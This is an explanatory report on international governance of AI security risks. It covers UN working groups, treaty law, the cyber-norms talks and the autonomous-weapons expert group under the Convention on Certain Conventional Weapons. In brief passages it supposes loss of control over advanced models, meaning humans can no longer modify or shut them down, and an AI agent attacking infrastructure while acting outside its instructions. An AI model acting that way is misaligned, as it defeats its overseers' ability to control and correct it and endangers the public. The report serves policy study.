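# Non-binding international working groups and the governance of AI security risks

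## What are working groups, treaties and agencies, and what can each do?

An international working group is a meeting of states, temporary or standing, that an existing body convenes under a written mandate. It can report and recommend but cannot make law. Governments have usually dealt jointly with the dangers that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to peace and security through such groups. Most work under either the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, or the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a treaty adopted in 1980 to which states can add protocols on particular weapons, as they have done for mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

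Critics who find working groups too weak usually want a binding treaty, an international AI agency, or both. A binding treaty is a written agreement that creates legal obligations for the states that consent to it. An international AI agency would be a permanent organisation with its own staff and powers such as setting standards, monitoring or inspecting. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a survey in which Maas and Villalobos had mapped 47 proposals for AI institutions by 2023, with purposes ranging from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions.

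The options overlap, since an agency with real powers would almost certainly need a treaty to found it, and some treaties began as a working group's report. But a state gives up some freedom of action when it joins a treaty, whereas joining a working group requires only some of its diplomats' time.

### From draft resolution to final report

To set up a working group in the General Assembly, one or more states draft a resolution, look for co-sponsors and bring the text to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. If the committee approves it, the full Assembly votes. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a recent case. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a resolution on AI in the military domain, 66 other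 states co-sponsored it, and in December 2025 the Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to every member state as well as to companies, academics and civil society. This mandate was among the lightest possible, because states were to share views and nobody had to produce an agreed text.

The Assembly can also create more durable bodies, since Article 22 of the United Nations Charter allows it to set up whatever subsidiary organs it needs. According to a United Nations digest of practice under Article 22, for example, the Assembly established an ad hoc committee on the legal protection of UN personnel in December 2001 to consider the Secretary-General's recommendations, and later took up the committee's report.

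Under the CCW, the parent body is the meeting of the states that have joined the convention. These states meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference every five years. The Fifth Review Conference created the group on autonomous weapons in 2016, and the parties have renewed its mandate since, most recently for 2024–26, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of their annual meeting.

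A working group's mandate sets its subject, length, decision rule and permitted output, and diplomats fight over it word by word. For 2024–26, the autonomous weapons group had the task to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". This limited the group to formulating elements rather than negotiating or drafting a treaty, and the consensus rule let any party stop it. The mandate also left open whether the instrument should be legally binding, so the group could complete its task without any state having agreed to a treaty.

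Membership varies with the type of group. A group of governmental experts (GGE) set up by the General Assembly usually has only 15 to 25 member states, while an open-ended working group (OEWG) is open to every UN member. The CCW's body on autonomous weapons is also called a group of governmental experts, but it is open to all parties to the convention. A small group can draft faster, but its members then have to persuade other states to accept the text. The Institute of International Law, in *Resolutions of the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1987), advised that bodies without full membership should represent the different regions and main legal systems, and that states with a particular interest in the matter should be able to take part in the drafting.

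The group then meets, but not for many days a year. The autonomous weapons group held formal sessions on ten days in 2025, five in March and five in September. Its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as delegations commented on it. The calendar can be set quickly. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project, timed one meeting of the CCW parties at 31 minutes, during which they skipped the general debate and scheduled the group's two sessions for 2026.

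At the end of a working group's work, the chair drafts a report. In a United Nations transcript, the chair of the autonomous weapons group said he planned to start the report with an introduction recalling the mandate, followed by a short factual account of the group's work since 2024. The chair later told the preparatory committee of the Review Conference that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

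The report then goes back to the parent body, which may act on it, set it aside or order further work. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged the Review Conference to adopt a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The parties instead agreed to continue work for another two years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

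### The consensus rule

Under a consensus rule, a body adopts a text only if no participating state formally objects. This is a little weaker than unanimity, since a state that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it pass. Each participating state still has a veto, over procedure as well as substance. *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, reports that Russia held up confirmation of the rules of procedure at the CCW parties' annual meeting in November 2023. It says the meeting lost more than a day and the delay forced delegates to work informally, which shut observers and civil society out of the substantive parts.

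Majority support is not enough to start formal negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text by August 2026, just over half of the convention's 128 parties. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that talks will continue to 2028.

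Governments accept the consensus rule mainly because it keeps the states with the most relevant weapons in the talks. Other governments learn more about what the United States, Russia and China will tolerate from a text on autonomous weapons that all three have let pass than from one adopted without their agreement. Human Rights Watch argues that some states have used consensus to block progress, so the rule protects the holdouts and achieves little in return. Both points can be true of the same working group in different years.

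In the General Assembly itself, by contrast, each member has one vote, and recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting. A large majority can therefore outvote a great power. In December 2025, the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with the United States and Russia among the six. Under UN rules, any representative can request a roll-call, which puts every state's position on record. But the Assembly's own working groups usually adopt their reports by consensus, so a majority that can pass a resolution in the plenary may not be enough to adopt a report in a working group.

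### Why the texts do not bind, and what does

A vote in the UN General Assembly does not create a legal duty for member states, even those that voted in favor. Under Articles 10, 11, 13 and 14 of the Charter, the Assembly may discuss, study and recommend, and its power over disarmament under Article 11 is likewise to recommend principles. If a question of peace and security calls for action, the Assembly must refer it to the Security Council, whose decisions bind member states but can be vetoed by any of its five permanent members. The Assembly does have authority over the UN's internal affairs. It approves the budget, and members must pay the share it assigns them. It can therefore require the United States to help fund a working group on military AI, but it cannot require the United States to follow that group's advice.

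A recommendation can still matter to the law. The Institute of International Law, a learned society of jurists, went through the ways in 1987:

- A resolution may restate existing law. If no state votes against it or abstains, there is a presumption that the restatement is correct, though a state can rebut it.
- It may help new customary law to form. Custom is law that arises when states follow a practice and regard it as obligatory, and a resolution can serve as evidence of what they regard as obligatory.
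- It may lay the ground for a treaty by naming the subjects and policies the treaty should cover, although states remain free to write something else.

The Institute also thought that many negative votes, or a few from states especially important to the matter, weaken these effects. The 2025 votes on AI were lopsided, but they lose much of their force because the objectors included two of the states most able to build the systems in question.

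A group under the CCW is no stronger, even though its parent is a binding treaty. The treaty binds its parties to the rules they have already accepted, but it does not give a meeting of experts the power to add new ones. To create a new rule on autonomous weapons, the parties would have to agree to negotiate a protocol, adopt its text, and then join it one by one.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules for that last step. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so a "protocol" or "pact" can be a treaty if states intend it to be one. The process is roughly as follows.

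1. The negotiating states adopt a text. By default this takes the consent of all of them, or two-thirds of those present and voting if they meet in an international conference, unless the same majority chooses another rule.
2. A state expresses its consent to be bound. Signature is enough if the treaty provides for that. Many treaties require ratification, a second act by which a state confirms its consent, usually after approval at home. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession.
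3. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime, unless it makes clear that it will not join.
4. The treaty enters into force on the terms it lays down, typically once a set number of states have ratified it. From then on its parties must perform it in good faith, and they cannot plead their own domestic law as an excuse.

A state joining a treaty may attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies a provision for that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state may also decline to join, and a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Similarly, an amendment does not bind an existing party that refuses to accept it. However, a treaty rule that has also become customary law can bind states that have not joined the treaty.

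So the vote that adopts a treaty's text does not bind a state, which must consent separately. States that tire of the consensus rule can negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did for the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, but that treaty does not bind the states that stay out of it.

The Assembly can help with the first hurdle even though it cannot legislate. In December 1966, for example, it passed a resolution convening the conference that wrote the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, according to a United Nations (2008) note on the convention's history.

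The parties to such treaties are states, but private companies build most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). A treaty would therefore apply to those companies only through the national laws that its parties pass and enforce.

### What each option can do in principle

The options are easier to compare by function than by name. The United Nations system's white paper on AI governance (2024), prepared by staff from more than 40 UN bodies, sorts institutional work into scientific assessment, norms and standards, monitoring and enforcement, and the spread of technology and skills. A slightly finer division is useful for security risks. Shared facts are an agreed picture of what systems can do and what has gone wrong. Norms are standards of expected conduct, whether or not they are law. Notification covers warnings, hotlines and the exchange of information.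 Verification is how states check whether others keep an agreement, and enforcement is the response when someone does not.

| Function | Working group | Binding treaty | International AI agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Yes, its main activity | Yes, if the parties hold regular meetings | Yes, in its governing body |
| Shared facts | Partly: briefings and agreed reports, no standing technical staff | Only if it requires states to share data or creates a body to collect it | Yes, with its own experts |
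| Norms | Can recommend voluntary ones | Can make them law for its parties | Can issue standards, which bind only if its founding treaty provides for that |
| Notification | Can set up voluntary channels | Can make notification a duty | Can receive and circulate notices |
| Legal obligation | No | Yes, for states that consent | Only within the powers states have given it |
| Verification | Can design a scheme, cannot run one | Can require it | Can carry it out where states grant access |
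| Enforcement | No, beyond publicity and pressure | Limited: suspension of benefits, dispute settlement, referral to the Security Council | Limited: can report a breach, but states must act on it |

The table shows what each option could do if states wanted it to. A treaty provides for verification only if states agree to include it, and an agency that cannot enter data centres would mostly do research.

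Of the functions in the table, notification gives working groups the most scope, because a hotline or a notice of exercises needs little law. Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measures" for voluntary steps like these that lower the risk of misreading another state's conduct. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the modern practice to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on rules for naval encounters in 1972. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to voluntarily exchange information about major military activities.

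States with opposed positions on autonomous weapons support confidence-building measures for AI, but Puscas found that they do so for different reasons. Some insist that these measures must not replace a binding instrument. Others, such as Russia and Türkiye, consider confidence-building worth pursuing for its own sake. The United Kingdom argued in 2023 that a treaty would be inadequate on its own, and that states would need practical measures even if they agreed on one. This argument seems right, but it supports having both, and a state that wants no treaty can also use it.

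The same history shows that an agreement's legal form is a poor guide to whether states will keep it or how closely others will monitor them. A state that breaks a non-binding declaration has broken a political promise, not a legal duty. The Stockholm Document of 1986 and the Vienna Document of 1990 were political commitments, yet the first contained verifiable measures and the second provided for on-site inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding, but the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme after joining it. Legal form does change the remedies. The victim of a treaty breach can claim reparation and may take countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful. If a declaration is broken, the victim can only protest or withdraw benefits it had no legal duty to provide. How much this difference affects what governments do probably varies with the subject.

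### The risks, and where each could go

There are several distinct AI security risks, and no single forum covers them all. Much of the relevant law predates AI but still applies. In war, the core of that law is international humanitarian law, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

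| Risk | Forums that could take it up | Law that already applies |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | CCW expert group; General Assembly | Humanitarian law |
| AI in military decisions | General Assembly and its Geneva exchanges; summits on responsible military AI outside the UN | Humanitarian law; the Charter's limits on the use of force |
| AI in nuclear command | Review meetings of the Non-Proliferation Treaty; Conference on Disarmament; talks among nuclear-armed states | The Charter; humanitarian law |
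| AI-aided cyber attack | The permanent UN mechanism on cyber security that states agreed on in 2025 | The Charter; the law of state responsibility |
| AI-aided biological attack | Meetings of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention; Security Council | That convention; Security Council Resolution 1540 |
| Loss of control over advanced systems | The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI; AI summits | No dedicated global treaty; the EU's AI Act within the EU |

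Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. Not every military drone fits this description, and some weapons that fit it use no AI. States have a well-established forum for discussing these weapons, the CCW, but the rules remain unsettled. States agree that humanitarian law applies but not on what it requires of the human operator. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross regard human control and judgment as an implicit legal requirement, while the United States treats them as useful guidance for complying with the law. The CCW focuses on armed conflict, so police use of these weapons and their spread to armed groups fall largely to other bodies.

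Most military AI sorts intelligence, proposes targets or advises commanders rather than acting as a weapon, and a human formally decides. In a report that UN Secretary-General António Guterres published in June 2025, states worried that such systems shorten the time for targeting decisions and make miscalculation and unintended escalation more likely. Governments have thought less about these systems than about autonomous weapons. Only 31 states sent in views for the report, against 73 for a similar exercise on those weapons a year earlier. Existing law governs the resulting attack, but Guterres noted uncertainty about how it applies to AI and recommended a dedicated process on the subject.

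Nuclear command is the case with the highest stakes and the least suitable forums. AI used in early warning or launch planning could produce a false alarm, or leave leaders too little time to question one. Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. No multilateral treaty requires this. The CCW covers only conventional weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its review meetings leave out some of the governments whose agreement would matter.

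The AI at issue in cyber and biological attacks is often an ordinary commercial product. A general-purpose model might help an attacker find software flaws, or guide someone with limited training through making a pathogen. International law on biological attacks is fairly strong. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and the Security Council's binding Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to act to keep them from non-state actors. But the convention has no inspection body, and neither text was written with developers of widely sold AI models in mind. The law on cyber attacks is less settled, because states disagree about how the general law on force and intervention applies to operations that cause no physical damage.

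The European Union has gone furthest in turning to developers. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the binding AI Act, directs companies with the riskiest models to assess four dangers by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Bruun and colleagues report that by January 2026 most major Western developers had signed the code, but Meta had refused, xAI had accepted only the safety and security chapter, and no Chinese company had endorsed it.

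Loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer control, modify or shut down a model, is the risk that international bodies cover least. The General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 members and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and either could examine the problem. Neither can oblige a state or a company to act, and the United States rejected the Dialogue from the start. Their mandates also cover only non-military AI, because the UN keeps civilian and military uses apart. This division fits the technology poorly, because a company can sell the same model to banks and to a defence ministry. A failure in the banks' copy would then fall to one set of forums and the same failure in the ministry's copy to another.

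## What did two decades of UN cyber talks achieve without a treaty?

Russia first raised state conduct in cyberspace in the UN's First Committee in 1998, and governments have discussed it at the UN for most of the time since. As with AI, the same code can serve civilian and military ends, private companies build most of it, and foreign governments cannot count it by satellite. The talks are therefore the longest available test of whether working groups can govern such a technology. They produced an agreement that international law applies to cyberspace, eleven voluntary norms, a directory of contact points and a permanent forum. There is little sign that they reduced attacks on critical infrastructure, which one of the norms was meant to prevent.

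### From expert groups to a permanent body

UN diplomats write "ICTs", for information and communications technologies, where most people would say "cyber". Since 2004 they have worked through these bodies:

| Years | Body | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | Expert group | 15 | No agreed report |
| 2009–10 | Expert group | 15 | Short report recommending talks on norms and confidence-building |
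| 2012–13 | Expert group | 15 | Agreement that international law applies |
| 2014–15 | Expert group | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–17 | Expert group | 25 | No agreed report |
| 2019–21 | Expert group | 25 | Detailed guidance on the norms |
| 2019–21 | Open-ended group | All UN members | Consensus report reaffirming the earlier results |
| 2021–25 | Open-ended group | All UN members | Contact directory, confidence-building measures, plan for a permanent body |
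| From 2026 | Global Mechanism | All UN members | First plenary in July 2026 |

In 2013, a group that included the United States, Russia and China agreed that states could not do as they liked online just because no treaty mentioned computers. But the agreement left open how international law applied. Members could agree that the UN Charter restricts the use of force without agreeing on whether wiping a bank's records counts as force.

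Two years later, a group of 20 governments wrote the eleven norms. In December 2015 the General Assembly, without a vote, called on all member states to be guided by the group's report, which turned a small group's text into an expectation of the whole UN. The report listed principles such as distinction and proportionality but did not name humanitarian law, the body of law they come from, because some members would not accept the name.

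That disagreement caused the next group to fail in 2017, when its members argued over a draft that would have affirmed the right of self-defence against cyber attacks, the right to take countermeasures, and the application of humanitarian law to cyber operations in war. Cuba's expert objected publicly that such language would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and legitimise unilateral punishment. The American expert replied that those who refused to affirm these rules seemed to believe that their states could act online without limits. Both had a point, because the rules that restrain violence also set out when a victim may hit back, and a state with strong forces gains more from that permission than a weak one does.

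The earlier reports still stood after the failure, but the process split. In 2018 the Assembly passed two rival resolutions, a Russian one that created an open-ended group and an American one that created another expert group. Both groups nonetheless adopted reports by consensus in the spring of 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms. Through the open-ended group, governments that had been outside the small expert groups helped shape the text.

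The next open-ended group held eleven substantive sessions between 2021 and 2025 under Singapore's ambassador, Burhan Gafoor. Its members argued over what should succeed it. France and others had proposed a permanent programme of action in 2020, while Russia proposed resolutions that kept the question inside the open-ended group. TASS's *Комитет ООН принял российский проект резолюции в сфере информационной безопасности* reports that the First Committee passed one of these in November 2022 by 112 votes to 52, with 10 abstentions. But a successor opposed by nearly a third of the voting states would have been of little use.

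Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, recounts that states settled on a single successor, the Global Mechanism, and adopted the group's final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes last-minute edits and deep divisions. Late in the talks, according to a Digital Watch summary of the session, many delegations complained that the chair's text had dropped its references to humanitarian law but kept minority proposals for new binding conventions. So eight years after the 2017 failure, negotiators were still giving up humanitarian law to get agreement. Russia's delegate Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, nonetheless said the group had demonstrated its relevance and effectiveness.

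The General Assembly endorsed the report in Resolution 80/16. According to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*, the Mechanism holds a plenary every year and a review conference every five years, and has two thematic groups, one for substantive issues and one for helping states build technical and legal capacity. Its agenda covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building. Its main advantage over its predecessors is probably that it is permanent, so states no longer have to negotiate a new mandate every few years and can't split over one as easily.

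The Mechanism is permanent, but states can still veto its decisions. Its first session, in March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would run the thematic groups, after Iran and Russia asked for changes, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil-society organisation, warned that progress would slow if states interpreted consensus as unanimity. Delegations adopted the agenda in July without objection. However, Russia vetoed the participation of some non-governmental groups that it considered politicised, and European states vetoed some Russian groups, according to *Всемирный механизм в действии*, an account of the July plenary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

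### What the norms ask of states

Three of the eleven norms concern things that states should not do:

- knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts with ICTs;
- damage critical infrastructure through ICT activity, or knowingly support others who do;
- harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use their own teams to attack.

The other eight call for cooperation or good practice. States should work together on the stability and security of ICTs, consider all relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident, and help each other prosecute criminal and terrorist use of these technologies. They should respect human rights online, protect their own critical infrastructure, and answer appropriate requests for help from a state whose infrastructure is under attack. They should also take steps to secure supply chains and encourage people who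 find software flaws to report them responsibly.

The norm on critical infrastructure most closely resembles an arms control rule. Under it, a state should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity, contrary to its obligations under international law, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its use in serving the public. The norm would apply, for example, if a military intelligence service broke into a neighbour's electricity company in peacetime and switched off the supply to a city.

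1. The act has to be the state's own, or one that it knowingly supports. An intelligence service is part of the state, and hackers on its payroll would count too. If the attackers are criminals whom the government merely ignores, the norm on the use of territory applies instead.
2. The act has to damage the infrastructure or impair its use. Cutting the power is enough, even if no equipment breaks. But a service that breaks in and quietly keeps its access, ready for a later crisis, has not yet impaired anything.
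3. The damage has to be intentional. If malicious code aimed at a company spreads by accident to a hospital, the attacker can argue that the hospital falls outside the norm.
4. The act has to be contrary to international law. Read literally, this means that the norm forbids nothing that was lawful before.

The last condition matters most because governments disagree about the law. France holds that a cyber intrusion can violate a state's sovereignty. The United Kingdom doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule, and would ask whether the intrusion amounted to coercive intervention or a use of force. Turning off a city's electricity would probably be unlawful on either view, but a short disruption of a port's booking system might not be.

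So the norm adds little to the law. Any value it has is political, because it singles out a class of targets that every UN member has agreed to treat as off limits. The 2021 expert group gave examples of these targets, such as energy, water, transport, health care and elections. It also left each state to decide which of its own infrastructure is critical, so a potential attacker may not know which targets are covered.

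### The contact directory and other tools

The open-ended group's most practical product is a global directory of contact points, in which each participating state names diplomatic and technical officials whom others can reach about an incident. If a hospital network in one country goes down and the traffic responsible seems to come from another, the first government can find the right office in the second, ask what is happening and request help. Gafoor said in a briefing that about 120 states, roughly 60% of the UN's members, had joined by October 2025 (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 18th plenary meeting*, 2025). The UN secretariat sends regular "ping" messages to check that the contacts respond, and runs simulation exercises.

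Governments that disagree about nearly everything else in these talks seem to like the directory. In July 2026, Zimbabwe's delegate called it one of the open-ended group's most practical achievements, according to a UN transcript. Russia wants to improve it and proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association that supports Moscow's position in the talks. A successful ping shows that somebody reads the messages, but a government under suspicion still might not give a truthful answer.

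States also agreed on eight voluntary confidence-building measures and continued work on a checklist for putting the norms into practice. A norm that calls on a state to protect its power grid has little effect in a country with no team to do it. The Dominican Republic's delegate said that, without capacity-building, the commitments would remain "words on a page". CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* reports that the European Union used the July plenary to urge states to put the existing confidence-building measures into practice early. The need to urge them suggests that agreeing on the measures was easier than carrying them out.

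### Have states kept to the norms?

Compliance with the norms has been poor since 2015. In December of that year, the month the Assembly endorsed them, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a campaign that included this attack and a second one on Ukraine's grid in 2016. The charges also covered NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and paralysed ports and companies around the world. Western governments also blamed Russia for disabling a satellite network as its troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That attack also knocked out modems elsewhere in Europe.

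Governments have also accused states other than Russia. The United States and the United Kingdom blamed North Korea for WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware that disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Albania broke off relations with Iran in 2022 over an attack on the Albanian government's online services. In February 2024, American agencies said that hackers working for China had kept hidden access to energy, water, transport and communications networks in the United States, in some cases for at least five years, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid, which President Trump denied. As the worked example shows, hidden access of this kind may not breach the norm, even though a state would want such access before carrying out an attack that does.

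Counts of attacks are less informative than they look. Microsoft reported in 2022 that the share of state attacks it detected that were aimed at critical infrastructure had risen from 20% to 40% within a year. It attributed much of the rise to Russia's attacks on Ukraine and its spying on Ukraine's allies. The figure counts spying on a power company together with shutting it down, and Microsoft mostly sees what happens to its own customers. A better count would separate espionage from disruption, but it would still depend on victims coming forward.

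Public attributions of cyber attacks are biased because they come mostly from Western governments and security companies, which have reasons to publicise some attacks and keep quiet about others. In mid-July 2026 the EU and the United Kingdom imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations from Russia over cyber attacks, and EU members repeated the accusation at the Mechanism's plenary, according to Kommersant. The Russian delegate called it "false and fabricated" and said his accusers had offered no proof. He then accused NATO of rehearsing attacks on Russian infrastructure and supporting Ukrainian hackers. The UN has no body that examines the evidence, so the other delegations had no agreed way to decide who was right.

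Even with a perfect record of attacks, researchers couldn't tell how many the norms prevented. A state may hold back because it fears retaliation, or because it doesn't want to lose its access to a power grid by causing one blackout, and outsiders can't distinguish these motives from respect for the norms. Showing that a norm made the difference would require something like minutes of a meeting at which officials dropped an operation because of it, and governments rarely publish those. There is also no comparison group, since the norms apply to every UN member.

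The most hopeful episode began in 2021, after criminals, probably based in Russia, shut down a major American fuel pipeline with ransomware. President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 types of infrastructure that should be off limits, and in January 2022 Russia announced that it had arrested members of a ransomware gang at the request of the United States. This is roughly what the norm on the use of territory calls for. But the pressure came from the US government rather than the UN, and the cooperation collapsed once Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

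The norms have had a clearer effect on what happens after an attack. When the EU condemned the satellite attack in 2022, it could hold Russia to standards that Russia had accepted at the UN. Such shared standards make it easier for governments to agree on joint statements or sanctions. In *Tech Won't Save Us*, an editorial for a disarmament monitor, Acheson (2025) observed that every delegation welcomed the progress of the talks even as states increasingly used cyberspace as a zone of conflict. The norms have not restrained Russia in Ukraine. Whether they have restrained anyone elsewhere is unknown, and the available evidence probably cannot settle the question.

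### Russia's proposal for a treaty

Russia proposes to address the weakness of voluntary norms with a binding convention on "international information security". In February 2025 Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that Russia and a group of like-minded states had submitted a draft concept for the convention to the UN. Lenta.ru's *Россия представила проект мировой информационной безопасности* (2025) reports that he presented it as a response to the use of information technology for geopolitical containment and to Western efforts to hold back other countries' technical development. NAIIS regards moving toward binding obligations as the Mechanism's most important function, and suggests that such obligations could protect supply chains and limit the spread of malicious software and hardware.

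Most Western governments, led by the United States, want any new rules to be voluntary. They have long argued that existing law already covers cyber operations, and that calling for a new treaty implies it doesn't. They also distrust the phrase "information security", which in Russian usage can cover the content people read as well as the networks that carry it. A treaty that used the phrase this way could give a government grounds to treat foreign journalism as an attack. UN members can write a treaty in this field. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime, also a Russian initiative, but it deals with criminals rather than states' own operations.

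The argument resumed in the First Committee in October 2026, when Russia tabled a draft resolution favouring a legally binding treaty centred on national sovereignty, according to the Senegalese outlet PressAfrik. France called Russia's conduct incompatible with the principles it advocates there. Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the Mechanism from outside when it could not do so from within. Australia backed these criticisms, while Iran took a milder line. The Russian delegation called the accusations baseless and said its text was neutral in substance and faithful to earlier UN work.

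Ukraine's complaint is partly about procedure. A year earlier, Gafoor had asked delegations to pass one resolution endorsing the final report and not to reopen what they had settled. A separate Russian draft moves the treaty question from the Mechanism, where the Western states can block it, to a majority vote. Russia's supporters could reasonably answer that every member has the right to table a resolution, and that the final report itself left room for new obligations. France's objection concerns Russia's record. It strongly supports a charge of hypocrisy, but it is a weak argument against a treaty, because a proposed rule can be good even if the country proposing it breaks rules.

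A better reason to doubt the proposal is that the main problem since 2015 has been states denying what they have done, with nobody able to prove it to the satisfaction of the rest. A convention would help with that only if it included a way to establish who carried out an attack, and the major cyber powers guard their methods for doing so. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force is already binding, and it did not stop the war in which many of these attacks took place.

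### AI in the cyber talks

The open-ended group identified AI security as a threat for the first time during its 2021–25 term, along with ransomware and the commercial sale of hacking tools. This gave the Mechanism grounds to discuss AI without first negotiating whether it could. One of its two thematic groups covers emerging ICT threats and the effects of new technology, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a collection of meeting summaries from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Both groups were due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

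At the July plenary, states mostly brought AI into existing disputes. China's delegate said that one country, evidently the United States, was building AI into its strategy for offensive cyber operations and drawing in big technology companies, which could lead to strategic miscalculation. He also objected that Western states were discussing the cyber abilities of the most advanced AI models in a narrow circle, although those models could help attackers and defenders everywhere. The American delegate said that threats come from particular countries, promised to name them, and started with Iran. Thailand proposed only that the capacity-building group prioritize advanced threats, including those involving AI.

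China's point about the narrow circle is fair, because a hospital in a poor country may face the same AI-aided attack as one in London and have less warning. But according to PressAfrik, the United States told the First Committee in October that the UN was not the right place to debate superintelligence in the military domain. Without American cooperation, the Mechanism would have little information about many of the most important models.

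The existing norms apply to much of the problem. A state that uses an AI model to break into a power grid is as responsible as one that uses a team of hackers, and the norm on reporting software flaws matters more if models can find those flaws quickly. The contact directory may become less useful because it relies on an official picking up a message and consulting colleagues, which could take longer than an automated attack. An attack that no government ordered, whether by criminals or by an AI agent acting outside its instructions, would fall mainly under the norms on territory and assistance, which set much lower expectations for states than the norm on critical infrastructure.

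## What has the expert group on autonomous weapons produced?

The expert group under the CCW has dealt with a single class of weapon, whereas the UN's cyber groups wrote norms for almost everything a state might do online. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems in Geneva since 2014 and have agreed on eleven guiding principles, a working definition of such a system, and a set of "elements" that an international instrument could contain, none of which is binding. In November 2026 the parties to the convention gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it should be a treaty.

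### From informal meetings to a draft text

The parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The formal group first met in 2017. UN documents call it the GGE on LAWS, for "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles by consensus. A government with an autonomous weapons programme could accept all eleven without changing the programme. The main ones are that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that states should check whether a new weapon is lawful before fielding it. Others concern the risk that terrorists acquire such weapons and the need not to hamper peaceful uses of the technology.

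The last principle calls the CCW an appropriate framework for the issue. According to a United Nations record of a 2023 First Committee debate, Russia's delegate cited the principles in support of a stronger claim, that the CCW group was "the only and best forum".

Over the next two years, the group was supposed to advise the Sixth Review Conference on what rules might be needed, but its members could not agree on a substantive report, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* (2021). At the conference in December 2021, Japan, the United States, Australia, South Korea, India, Russia and Israel all opposed negotiations on a binding instrument. The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021) also reports that China was willing to consider binding rules once states had agreed on definitions, which they were far from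 doing. Campaigners now mostly blame Russia and the United States, but the opposition in 2021 was broader and included several American allies.

The group did better in May 2023, when it adopted a report with some practical content. In it, the group said states should limit the types of targets these weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). That November the parties agreed on the 2024–26 mandate. Stop Killer Robots suspected that some governments wanted such a long mandate because it would discourage the General Assembly, where those governments have no veto, from taking up the subject.

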